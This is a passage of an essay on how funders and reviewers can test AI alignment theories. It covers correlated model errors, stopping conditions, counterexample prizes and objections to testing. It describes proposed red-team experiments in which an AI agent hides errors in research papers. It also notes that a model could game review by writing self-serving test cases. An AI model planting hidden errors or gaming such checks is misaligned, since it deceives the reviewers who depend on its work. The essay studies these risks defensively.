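Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

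These were mostly questions with fixed answers, so the figures don't apply directly to theories. But they are a reason not to count approval from three chatbots as three independent checks. A proof checker, an experiment with planted faults and a specialist who has worked on the same problem are likely to fail for different reasons.

### What programmes and funders can do

Funders can choose reviewers who are unlikely to miss the same errors as the team. If a team wrote its theory with Claude, a reviewer who uses another model adds more than one who relies on Claude, and a reviewer who tries to build a system that is a counterexample to the definition adds more still. Two people who both review by reading the argument closely can also miss the same flaw, as happened for 13 years with AIXI's Pareto optimality.

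They can also agree on a stopping condition before the work begins. MIRI abandoned its main research push when its leaders lost hope in it, but few research groups are as willing to declare failure. A grant for the theory of household harmony might specify that after a year, two outsiders will each apply the definition to the same 40 cases. If they disagree on more than eight, the funding ends or the team starts again with another definition. The condition has to be set first because afterwards there is always an argument for continuing, which is also why authors should decide in advance how much to trust a fresh model.

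A programme could also pay for counterexamples, for instance by offering a prize for a robot that meets a theory's definition of "safe" and still breaks every vase in the house. Authors mostly look for confirmation, and a prize gives other people a reason to look for faults. If the definition is too vague for a judge to award the prize, the programme has learned that at little expense.

An unclaimed prize for finding a flaw in a theory is reassuring only if people seriously tried to win it. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of finding an existing flaw, the flaw survives two attempts 81% of the time and 20 attempts 12% of the time. AI agents make it easier to run many attempts, but attempts by copies of one model aren't independent. The case for both prizes and stopping conditions rests on argument, since neither has a track record in alignment theory.

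Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI propose experiments that could give better evidence about review. In one, a red team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team tries to find them with AI help. This would produce a catalogue of the errors that each kind of review misses. For formal theory, the hidden errors could include contradictory assumptions and definitions that every system satisfies, which would test several of the review steps directly.

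One proposal is to give agents the notes and code from a finished project and compare how agents and people continue it. Another is to test whether agents can predict events that depend on one another, because combining evidence that shares assumptions is one of the main concerns behind these proposals.

Their most unusual idea is "compactification". An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and a second agent would read only those papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. The condensed version would be scored on how accurate the predictions were. People would then have far less to check. But the score rewards agreement with the original research, so if all of that research relied on a mistaken framework, the best condensed version would contain the same mistake, though someone might notice it there.

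As part of its funding programme, UK AISI asks researchers in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* to turn the conceptual difficulties of alignment into concrete, measurable tasks. If a theorist's definition of honesty correctly sorted the cases in such a task, the theorist would have evidence that a reviewer could check without trusting the theorist.

### Objections to testing

Charlie Steiner, who criticised eggsyntax's rules, worried that newcomers would feel threatened or shut out by them. That concern is fair for preregistered experiments, which require skills that take years to learn, but the early steps require much less training. Anyone can restate a theorem or try it on an idle robot, and a result that a stranger can repeat in five minutes most helps people without credentials. Outsiders can fare worse under informal judgment. One commenter recalled professors who had studied online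 schools until the Open University opened, and who then looked for reasons to call its work uninteresting.

Authors can game some of the steps. A model can write a "trivial cases" paragraph that tests the definition only on systems it was bound to reject, or predict something everyone already believed. Reviewers should therefore choose the cases themselves, after the author has submitted the definition. To pass, the definition must then correctly sort cases the author didn't know in advance, so passing would mean the author has improved the theory.

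The objection about early ideas is the most serious. If each of seven independent tests passes 90% of substantive theories, only 48% of those theories will pass all seven. A programme that required a theory to pass every test would reject more than half of the substantive ones, and early theories would probably do worse than average. One of eggsyntax's commenters pointed out that physicists didn't at first regard Richard Feynman's diagrams as real science. eggsyntax found the thought of discouraging a future Feynman horrifying, but replied that many of the submissions in question add together quantities with different units.

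When a framework fails a step, researchers should usually narrow their claims rather than abandon the work. When Skalse and colleagues found that a constant reward met their definition trivially, they set that case aside and kept working. An author who can't yet name a system that meets the assumptions can publish the definition as a proposal and leave out the word "guarantee". A funder can support that work with a small grant and a review date. But it is reasonable to insist that a theory pass every step before anyone deploys an AI system because of it.
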